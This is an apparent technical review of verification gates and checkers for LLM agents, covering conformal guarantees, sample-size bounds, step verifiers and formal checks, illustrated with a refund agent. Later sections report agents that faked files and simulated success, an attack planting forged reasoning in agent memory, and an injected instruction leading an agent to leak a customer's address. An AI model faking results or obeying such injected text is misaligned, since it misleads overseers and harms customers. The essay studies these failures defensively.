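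The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that nothing distinguishes the new answer from the old ones in advance. It holds for any scorer, even one that assigns scores at random. With random scores, however, calibration would set the threshold so high that it would delete most claims, true or false. A good scorer matters because it leaves more of the answer intact.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in earlier work by crowd workers. On short biographies, the method removed about half the claims, and the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%. On search questions and maths problems, that share rose by about 15 points from roughly 75%, and the method removed about a quarter of the claims for search questions and about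 a tenth for maths problems.

The guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset in half, the average result was close to the target, but results from individual splits had a standard deviation of about nine points. Some of that variation comes from the small test halves, but a team that calibrates once on 25 answers could still end up well below its target.

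A further problem for an agent's gate is that an answer with every claim deleted counts as correct. Suppose the shop chooses a target of 95% and processes 1,000 requests. Up to 50 of the shortened answers may contain a false claim. If only 100 answers still approve a refund, all 50 answers with false claims could be among them, and half the refunds would be wrong even though the guarantee held.

Entailment models can be useful in this scheme. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, used small ones to score claims against reference texts. On biographies, the best one kept at least as much correct information as far larger language models did, with much less computation. But every scorer they tried lost most of the true claims when the target was high.

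### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which "p² is even" has no support once a filter removes "p² = 2q²".

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. Each remaining claim must follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter removes risky claims and all claims that depend on them, and labelled examples set the permitted risk as before.

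On competition maths problems, the method reached 90% on this standard while keeping close to 80% of the claims. A filter that treated claims as independent missed its targets. This is the best evidence that calibration can work for reasoning as well as for facts. But at the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer. The rest were correct but incomplete, so they would be of little use to an agent that has to decide whether to pay.

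The graphs also assume that a claim that follows from some facts will still follow when more sound facts are added. This assumption suits mathematics better than customer service. For example, the damage claim looked honest only until the shop learned of six earlier ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same assumption to scientific writing.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for long outputs. They also point out that the guarantee concerns correctness as the annotators understood it. If an annotator accepts a missing step in the calibration set, the filter will accept such steps later.

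### Stopping an agent partway

An agent's gate has to decide before the run is over, and every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, a method first released in December 2025, deal with this by testing the whole sequence of scores. After each step t, the method estimates

Mₜ = p(scores so far | failing run) / p(scores so far | successful run)

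A value of 20 means that the scores so far are 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The method learns this ratio from labelled runs, then finds the highest value reached by each successful run in a second labelled set. It uses these values to set a threshold that few successful runs should exceed, and stops any new run that exceeds it. Because the threshold is based on the highest value in the whole run, the chance of a false alarm doesn't add up from step to step.

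The guarantee is that, with a chosen level of confidence, the gate will stop at most a fraction α of successful runs. This holds only if future successful runs are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled ones. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 40%. Their method stopped 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones. Applying a cut-off of 0.4 directly to the checker's scores stopped 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones.

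E-valuator kept false alarms within its guaranteed limit on all six datasets. The guarantee sets no limit on missed failures, which made up 22% of failing runs on HotpotQA. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the roles of successful and failing runs to limit missed failures instead. The gate would then hold an action back until the scores gave enough evidence of success. Either way, a run counts as successful if its final answer is correct, even if its reasoning is invalid.

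### Certificates that are seldom issued

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studies a guarantee that seems closer to what users need, a limit on the share of accepted chains whose answers are wrong. The method may issue no certificate if the labelled data are too weak. The guarantee is that no more than, say, 10% of calibration sets will lead to a false certificate.

Calibration sets that lead to no certificate count towards that guarantee as successes. If the method issues a certificate for only 5% of calibration sets, all of those certificates could be false and the 10% limit would still hold. More generally,

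P(false | issued) ≤ δ / P(issued)

where δ is the permitted failure rate. In simulations where the true error rate was known, Balaji found false certificates in at most 0.3% of all calibrations. In one setting, however, the method issued a certificate in only 0.4% of calibrations, and 69% of those certificates were false. They were usually not far off, with a median excess of 4% to 12% of the target in nearly every setting. With a better checker (an AUC of 0.82) and a looser target, the method issued certificates in 56% of calibrations and only 0.3% of them were false.

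Balaji also tested the method on maths answers from seven small open models, using 67 to 158 labelled problems for calibration. The checkers used signals such as the model's confidence and internal activity, not entailment. For 15 of the 21 pairs of model and checker, at most a tenth of the calibration sets produced a certificate when the target was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate. An improved procedure raised the average share of calibration sets that produced a certificate from 10% to 28%.

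### How many faulty cases it takes

The simplest way to certify a gate is to fix its threshold, show it faulty cases and count the misses. If the true missed-error rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a team needs that chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p. Any miss in the test raises the requirement.

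| Missed-error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The 2,995 cases must all be faulty, so if a tenth of the agent's decisions are faulty, the shop must check about 30,000 decisions to find enough. If the agent improves until only one decision in 100 is faulty, the shop must check about 300,000. If the shop tries 20 thresholds on the same cases and keeps one that has no misses, the usual correction for multiple comparisons raises the number of faulty cases needed from 2,995 to about 6,000.

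The test cases must also be independent, because three thousand rewordings of one misread policy clause may show only that the gate catches that mistake. The labels must be nearly perfect too, since each mislabelled case can look like a miss by the gate.

Checking a model's work less often delays the guarantee. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that updates its guarantee as a model works. The paper set a lenient target of keeping the error rate below 40%. The first guarantee came after about 70 rounds when a checker with the right answers checked every round, and after about 705 when it checked one round in ten.

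Having enough data won't help if the metric ranks cases badly. Under the normal-curve assumption used earlier for AUCs, a metric with an AUC of 0.86 would have to stop about 94% of sound decisions to miss only one error in 1,000. With an AUC of 0.95, it would still have to stop about 78%. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise notes that raising the threshold can't make up for an unreliable scorer in a related method, which calibrates which evidence a checker reads.

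### Verifiers that never accept a faulty chain

A limit of 0.1% still lets some errors through. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask when a program could learn from examples to accept no faulty reasoning at all. They start with a weaker goal, a verifier that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of chains. If the learner chooses from a finite set of H candidate verifiers, and one of them is always right, it needs about

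(1/ε) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

labelled chains, where δ is the chance that learning fails. With a million candidates, an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 16,800.

Such a verifier is safe only for reasoning chains like those in its training data. If an agent is told that its third step is wrong, it will try a different one. Balcan and colleagues point out that the new chain may be unlike anything in the training data, and that after enough attempts a faulty chain may pass.

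A stronger goal is a verifier that rejects every possible faulty chain for all but a fraction ε of problems. The same number of examples is enough, but only under strict conditions. A "gold standard" reasoner must supply every correct chain for each training problem, so that the learner can treat any departure from them as a fault. The set of possible steps must be finite, one of the candidate verifiers must be exactly right, and future problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems.

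These conditions are hard to meet in ordinary language because people can word a correct argument in many ways. The verifier would also reject a correct chain that the gold standard didn't produce. A shop that could list every correct chain for each refund request could probably decide the requests with ordinary code.

If the reasoner supplies one random correct chain per problem, the learner can build a verifier that accepts a chain only when every candidate that fits the training data accepts it. This verifier never accepts a faulty chain, but the number of examples it needs grows with the number of candidates, H, instead of with the logarithm of H. With a million candidates, the formula in the proof requires about 7 billion examples for the verifier to accept at least 90% of the correct chains on all but 0.1% of problems. A neural network has far more than a million possible settings.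 These formulas describe the worst case, so a real checker might learn from far less data, but the theorem would then not guarantee its performance.

### New conditions and opponents

A certificate from 2,995 faulty refund decisions applies to future faulty decisions of the same kinds in the same proportions. Suppose the shop starts handling warranties, and 5% of the faulty decisions are now of a kind that the gate misses half the time. Even if the gate still misses only 0.1% of the rest, its overall missed-error rate is

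0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 2.6%

That is 26 times the certified limit, and nothing in the original test would reveal it.

Earlier evidence showed that metrics become less accurate on new material, and calibrated guarantees fail there too. Chen and colleagues set thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by a small Qwen model. The share of answers without a false claim fell below the target, most clearly on maths problems and at high targets. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

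Balaji applied thresholds set on grade-school maths to other reasoning tasks. The error rate among accepted chains exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Typically, accepted chains were wrong almost as often as all chains on the new task, so the checker barely lowered the error rate.

An opponent is worse than an accidental change because an opponent looks for cases the gate misses. A customer who finds a wording that always gets past the gate can reuse and share it. The gate then misses 100% of the errors on those requests, whatever its missed-error rate was in the test.

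The guarantee for the stronger verifiers of Balcan and colleagues covers every chain of reasoning for a given problem, so it would still hold if an agent kept rewriting its reasoning. The version of the guarantee that needs fewer examples doesn't cover a customer who invents new kinds of request, because that changes the problems.

A team can restore a statistical guarantee if it knows exactly how answers are selected. Balaji found that when a model wrote 32 answers and kept the one the checker scored highest, the error rate among accepted answers rose to as much as 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on answers selected in the same way made the guarantee valid again. But in three of the four main combinations of model and checker, the gate then accepted at most 0.5% of answers on average.

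## What does a gate achieve inside an agent pipeline?

We can infer little about a whole run from an error limit for one decision, because a gate that checks every step can fail at each one. The refund agent might look up the order, read the policy, search the customer's history, work out the dates and draft a reply before it pays.

### Twenty steps and one gate

Suppose a run takes 20 steps and each step has a 5% chance of being faulty. The gate catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly stops 10% of sound ones, and all of these events are independent. Without the gate, the share of runs with at least one error is

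1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A step passes if it is sound and the gate accepts it (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or if it is faulty and the gate misses it (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010). In total, 86.5% of steps pass. Over 20 steps,

runs that pass every check = 0.865²⁰ = 5.5%

share of those with an error = 1 − (0.855/0.865)²⁰ = 21%

The gate cuts the share of runs with an error from 64% overall to 21% among runs that finish without an alarm. However, only about 55 of every 1,000 runs finish without an alarm, and even an error-free run has only a 12% chance of passing all 20 checks.

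*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, recommends reporting two such figures together. Coverage is the share of requests a system answers, here 5.5%, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 21%. A low selective risk means little without the coverage, because a system can look reliable by refusing nearly everything.

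About 70% of the alarms are false, because at each step the gate raises a false alarm 9.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.10) and a real one 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.80). A person who reviewed each alarm and then let the run continue would see an average of 2.7 alarms per run, 1.9 of them false. Even if that person corrected every error the gate caught, 18% of runs would still contain an error.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% would make the gate far more usable. About 36% of runs would finish, and 81% of alarms would flag real errors. But 19% of the finished runs would still contain an error, because the gate would miss just as many faulty steps.

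### What retries change

In many designs, the run doesn't end when the gate stops a step. The agent rewrites the step instead, so the result depends on what it changes.

| After an alarm | Runs that finish | Finished runs with an error |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 5.5% | 21% |
| The agent rewrites the step until it passes, with a fresh 5% chance of error each time | 100% | 21% |
| The same, but each rewrite has a 26% chance of error | 100% | 33% |
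| The agent gets three attempts, but a step it gets wrong stays wrong | 58% | 40% |

The second row is the best case for a gate. Every run finishes, the share of clean runs rises from 36% without a gate to 79% with one, and the number of steps the agent writes rises only from 20 to about 23.

The 26% in the third row comes from an experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). A small model, told to revise its solutions to grade-school maths problems without being given a reason, broke 69 of 265 correct ones. A false alarm likewise makes an agent change a step that was right. On a test of following instructions, the same request slightly raised the share of requirements met, from 84% to 87%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model could reread the instructions but had nothing further to consult about a finished calculation.

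The last row describes the agent that misunderstands the policy and so repeats its mistake in every version. That row again relies on the assumption that the gate's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next.

How much a second gate helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If two gates like this one made independent mistakes and the agent rewrote every stopped step, 5% of finished runs would contain an error. If both gates missed exactly the same errors, the figure would be 23%. That is slightly worse than with one gate, because the second would add false alarms and each rewrite of a sound step could introduce a new error. Yu and colleagues warn that a judge and a generator from the same model family may share mistakes, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

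### Finding the step that went wrong

A retry also has to target the right step. If the agent looked up the wrong order at step 3 and the gate stops it at step 9, rewriting step 9 won't help.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, tested whether language models can find the source of such errors. They collected 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps, from seven agent systems. For each of the 443 runs that ended in a wrong answer, annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. Thirteen LLM judges then read the runs and named the responsible step. The study included no entailment models.

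The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the faulty runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The results varied greatly by type of error.

| Where the error began | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five closed models | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| Wrong information from the user | 50.7% | 47.9% | 7.4% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 34.6% | 8.8% |
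| Planning | 25.4% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 11.6% | 7.2% |

Tool errors, such as leaving out a necessary call or passing the wrong argument, may not show in the wording. If the refund agent looks up order 4171 instead of 4117, it can still accurately describe the record it receives and reason soundly from it.

GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. When Liu and colleagues instead showed it one step at a time and stopped at its first alarm, as a gate would, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

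These figures understate how well the judges would do on ordinary runs, because the team kept only runs on which four LLM judges had disagreed. People also found the task hard, initially agreeing on the responsible step in about 78% of cases. The annotators worked from draft solutions by versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have favoured those two judges.

A gate can stop a run without locating where the error began, but the judges were also unreliable at the simpler task of detecting whether a run had gone wrong. Their best macro-F1 was 70.2, compared with 48.5 for guessing.

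### Checking each step before the next

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that step checks can help. Its system answers questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model writes each step as a single relation between two things, such as "parcel, delivered on, 9 March". A separate verifier checks the step against the passages and the earlier steps. If the verifier finds an error, it explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the model can retry up to three times.

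The verifier is a language model with 8 billion parameters, not an entailment model. Kwon and colleagues trained it on about 11,500 examples, many with planted errors. They tested it with five small or medium-sized models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.7% | 63.9% |
| The model checks its own steps | 75.2% | 63.3% |
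| Separate verifier | 85.6% | 75.6% |

Self-checking made the answers slightly worse on average, and one model's score fell from 80.7% to 75.1%. The separate verifier helped all five models. It also helped two stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only by about three points, and those tests used just 100 questions per dataset.

The content of the verifier's feedback mattered as much as flagging the error. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 77.9% when the verifier only explained what was wrong, and 85.4% when it only suggested how to fix it. A gate that returns only a score gives an agent even less information to act on.

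The conditions favoured the verifier. Its training examples came from the same three datasets as the test questions, the passages contained the necessary evidence, and the team removed questions whose answers it couldn't trace through that evidence. An LLM judge marked the answers, but a second judge also ranked the separate verifier first. The results measure final answers rather than how often the verifier missed an error, and about one answer in seven was still wrong.

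A verifier can do harm when the system relies on it too heavily. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a process reward model as the verifier to guide a small mathematics model through five sets of problems. In beam search, the system repeatedly proposes several next steps and continues from those with the highest scores. Step scores guided this search well on MATH, which resembles the verifier's training data, but badly on most other subjects.

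| Method | MATH | Science | Common sense | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 70.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 47.9% |
| Majority vote over 25 attempts | 76.5% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 56.2% |
| Beam search on step scores | 77.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 46.0% |
| New method | 81.1% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 63.1% |

On science questions, beam search did 11 points worse than a single attempt with no verifier. More search made the results even worse, because a wider search has more chances to find a wrong step that the verifier scores highly.

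The new method treats the scores as odds, not as a ranking. It accepts a proposed step with probability

(V × Q)^α

where V is the estimated chance that the step is correct, Q is the estimated chance that the solution will succeed from there, and α sets how strictly the method follows the two scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer. The random acceptance keeps the solutions varied, so they are less likely to share one mistake of the verifier's.

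This is a good way to find answers, but it isn't a safety gate, because the system tries at most five proposals per step and, if it rejects them all, picks one of them anyway. With the mildest setting (α = 1), that happened at about 46% of steps. A wrong answer in a maths test does no harm, but an agent about to send money should stop when every proposal has failed. The method also generated about 26 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

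### What the text doesn't show

A gate can use only the information its designers give it. Kumar and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing three LLM judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, with and without the source document. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten, so paying for a more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing document.

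In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't give the cost. A judge given only the reply flagged no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them included a price range per square foot.

Acting on such a judge's reports can be worse than having no judge. In the instruction-following test, one round of revisions based on reports from a judge that couldn't see the instructions lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. The revisions fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the answers had met. Three rounds on a smaller set lowered the share from 85% to 68%. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if those were in a system prompt, and the share still fell by eight points. A refund gate that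 sees the customer's message but not the shop's policy would lack much the same kind of information.

Giving the gate every document doesn't help if one of them is false. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which agents that couldn't complete a task created fake files and simulated success. If a gate uses such a file as its grounding text, the agent's false report will agree with the file. A tool can cause the same problem without any deception, for instance by returning an old copy of the order.

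An agent's own mistakes can also become its sources. Suppose the gate fails to catch the false claim "This customer is entitled to 60 days", and the agent saves it in its notes. The next time the customer writes, the claim passes with a high score because the notes entail it. Yu and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which forged reasoning enters an agent's memory and the agent later reuses it. They recommend checking claims before an agent stores them, and point out that recording who wrote a claim doesn't make it true.

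Missing evidence is harder to notice than false evidence. Kwon and colleagues also removed one necessary passage from each question and trained their verifier to trigger a search when it found a gap. Three models answered 44.9% of these questions correctly without the search and 85.8% with it. The gap in those questions was visible because the chain couldn't reach an answer without the missing fact. But the refund agent can build a complete argument for trusting a customer's damage claim without learning of six earlier claims.

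In their survey, Yu and colleagues suggest that a gate should treat "unknown" as a separate result. A claim that the designated source doesn't support fails a grounding check but may still be true, and checking the same source again can't settle whether it is. They recommend sending such claims for further search, a question to the user or human review, and never counting them as supported.

Some harmful actions follow correctly from accurate text. Suppose an attacker adds a line to the agent's instructions telling it to send a customer's address to anyone who quotes the order number. A stranger quotes the number, and the agent reasons that it should send the address. Every statement matches the text and the conclusion follows, so an entailment check would pass the reasoning. As Yu and colleagues note, disclosing something without permission is a failure even when every word is true. Preventing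 the disclosure requires a rule about what the agent may do, from a source that the attacker can't edit.

### Code, rules and proofs

Other kinds of check can establish things that a text score can't, although each has its own gap.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment metric or LLM judge | A model rates the claim as supported | The model's judgement, the source, anything left out |
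| Running a program | The program gave the expected results on these tests | Other inputs, security, a misread requirement |
| Rule applied to records | The recorded values satisfy the rule | The records, a missing or badly written rule |
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated formulas | The translation into formulas, the facts put into them |

A program's tests can be too weak. Yu and colleagues cite research in which programs that had passed the original tests failed stricter ones. A rule in code, such as one that compares 34 days with 30, gives the same result however the agent words its argument.

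Formal logic extends this to arguments with several steps. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system in which a language model translates each reasoning step into first-order logic, which gives words such as "and", "if" and "every" fixed meanings. A program called Z3 then checks whether the new formula follows from those already accepted. If it neither follows from them nor contradicts them, the system searches the source for further premises that would support it. A step that fails is labelled "contradiction", "ungrounded" (the system found no sufficient premises) or "untranslatable".

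If the policy's rule is "the policy allows a refund if and only if at most 30 days have passed", then that rule and "34 days have passed" together imply that the policy doesn't allow this refund, which contradicts the agent's conclusion. This check uses no score threshold, and rewording the argument can't change the result unless it changes the formulas.

The verdict depends on the translation, however. If the model writes only "if at most 30 days have passed, the policy allows a refund", the formulas no longer rule out the late refund, and the agent's step counts as ungrounded instead of contradictory. It would be worse if the model read "30 days" as 30 working days. There are at most 25 working days between 9 March and 12 April, so Z3 would validly prove from the mistranslated policy that the refund is due.

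Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's actions. In FormalJudge, a program reads simple facts such as prices from the agent's records, and a language model extracts the other facts. The system then writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language for proving properties of code, and the Z3 solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

The paper's illustration contains a small translation error. A user planning a trip to Paris says that the hotel stay must start on the day the flight arrives. The flight arrives on 16 March and the agent books a hotel from 15 March, so the booking rightly fails the check. But the formula requires only that the stay start on or after the arrival day. A booking from 18 March would pass, leaving the traveller without a hotel for two nights.

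The system still did better than the alternatives in the paper's tests. The next table gives accuracy averaged over seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model throughout.

| Test | LLM judge | LLM judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Breaking a user's requirements | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Faking results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

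"Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of three language models, each of which judged every run three times. No person labelled the runs. Claude Opus 4.5 was on the panel, but when it judged alone, it agreed with the panel on unsafe actions only about 60% of the time. This suggests that the labels depend a good deal on how the evidence is presented to the judges.

Even so, the comparison with Python is informative, because neither method leaves the logic to the judge. Much of FormalJudge's advantage may come from breaking the question into small facts, since the proofs are usually simple. For example, comparing a $750 total with an $800 budget doesn't need a theorem prover. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the remaining errors arose when the language model turned requirements into rules or extracted facts from the record.

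### The metric as a first filter

The main argument for layering these checks is that some need far more resources than others. A small entailment model can score every sentence an agent writes, while LLM judges, formal translation and human review can cover fewer cases but check them more closely. Yu and colleagues recommend using a fast screen to select cases for stronger checks.

How the layers connect matters more than how many there are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 steps are faulty and the earlier gate serves as the filter. Suppose also that a stronger check catches 95% of faulty steps and stops 2% of sound ones, and that the filter and the check make independent mistakes.

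| Arrangement | Stronger checks run | Faulty steps missed | Sound steps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 0 | 10 | 95 |
| Stronger check on steps the filter flags | 135 | 12 | 2 |
| Stronger check on steps the filter passes | 865 | 0.5 | 112 |
| Stronger check on every step | 1,000 | 2.5 | 19 |

The second arrangement takes little compute and removes nearly all the false alarms, but it misses slightly more errors than the filter alone. The stronger check examines only the steps that the filter flags, so the ten faulty steps that the filter passed never reach it, and it wrongly clears two that the filter caught. Even with a perfect stronger check, this arrangement couldn't catch more errors than the filter alone.

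A step that can do lasting harm should therefore get a strong check even if the filter approves it. A refund run may have 20 steps but only one payment, so a strong check before every payment adds one check per run. For the shop, the metric could compare each of the agent's claims with the records, and low-scoring claims could go to a judge that sees the records, the policy and the earlier steps. The judge would suggest a correction, and the run would stop after a fixed number of failed attempts. Before any payment, code would recalculate the dates from the database and confirm that the agent may pay that amount, whatever the earlier scores were. A person would approve large or unusual payments.

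Some evidence suggests that an entailment model can do the first job. Kumar and colleagues used one to build a graph that links each claim in an answer to the evidence for and against it. On 390 answers based on retrieved documents, this method detected 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for an LLM judge that saw the same sources. Using the same entailment model to compare sentences in pairs detected only 64%.

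The graph was far too strict to block answers on its own, because it raised an average of 5.6 false alarms per sound answer. The LLM judge raised 7.5. On summaries that reworded their sources, the graph flagged 96% of the faulty ones and 92% of the sound ones, so it would have sent almost all of them to the second layer.

A lightweight first stage can also select the source text given to the judge. When Kumar and colleagues gave the LLM judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. The number of errors it wrongly flagged rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per sound answer. These tests used questions with short answers, and checking a claim that condenses a long case file might require far more than three sentences.

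No experiment described here tested the whole layered design. The agent studies used LLM judges, a trained verifier, a process reward model or formal checks, and none used an entailment metric as the first filter. E-valuator could limit false alarms across a run, but its guarantee covers missed failures only if the user sets it up that way. Yu and colleagues found that shared benchmarks rarely test a complete policy, including when a system should ask a question, call in a person or undo an action.

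Companies can already buy the first layer. AWS lists summarisation, paraphrasing and question answering as supported uses of its grounding check. The basic tier doesn't support conversation, so the refund agent's chats with customers would need the other tier, which also accepts responses that contain reasoning. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* page describes two kinds of filter, one for grounding and one for relevance, and neither tests whether an action is permitted.

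AWS suggests in its news blog that a customer-facing financial application may need a high threshold, and warns that this will block more responses. The filter can only block a response or report it, so a team that wants retries, human review or a separate check on the payment has to build them outside the filter.
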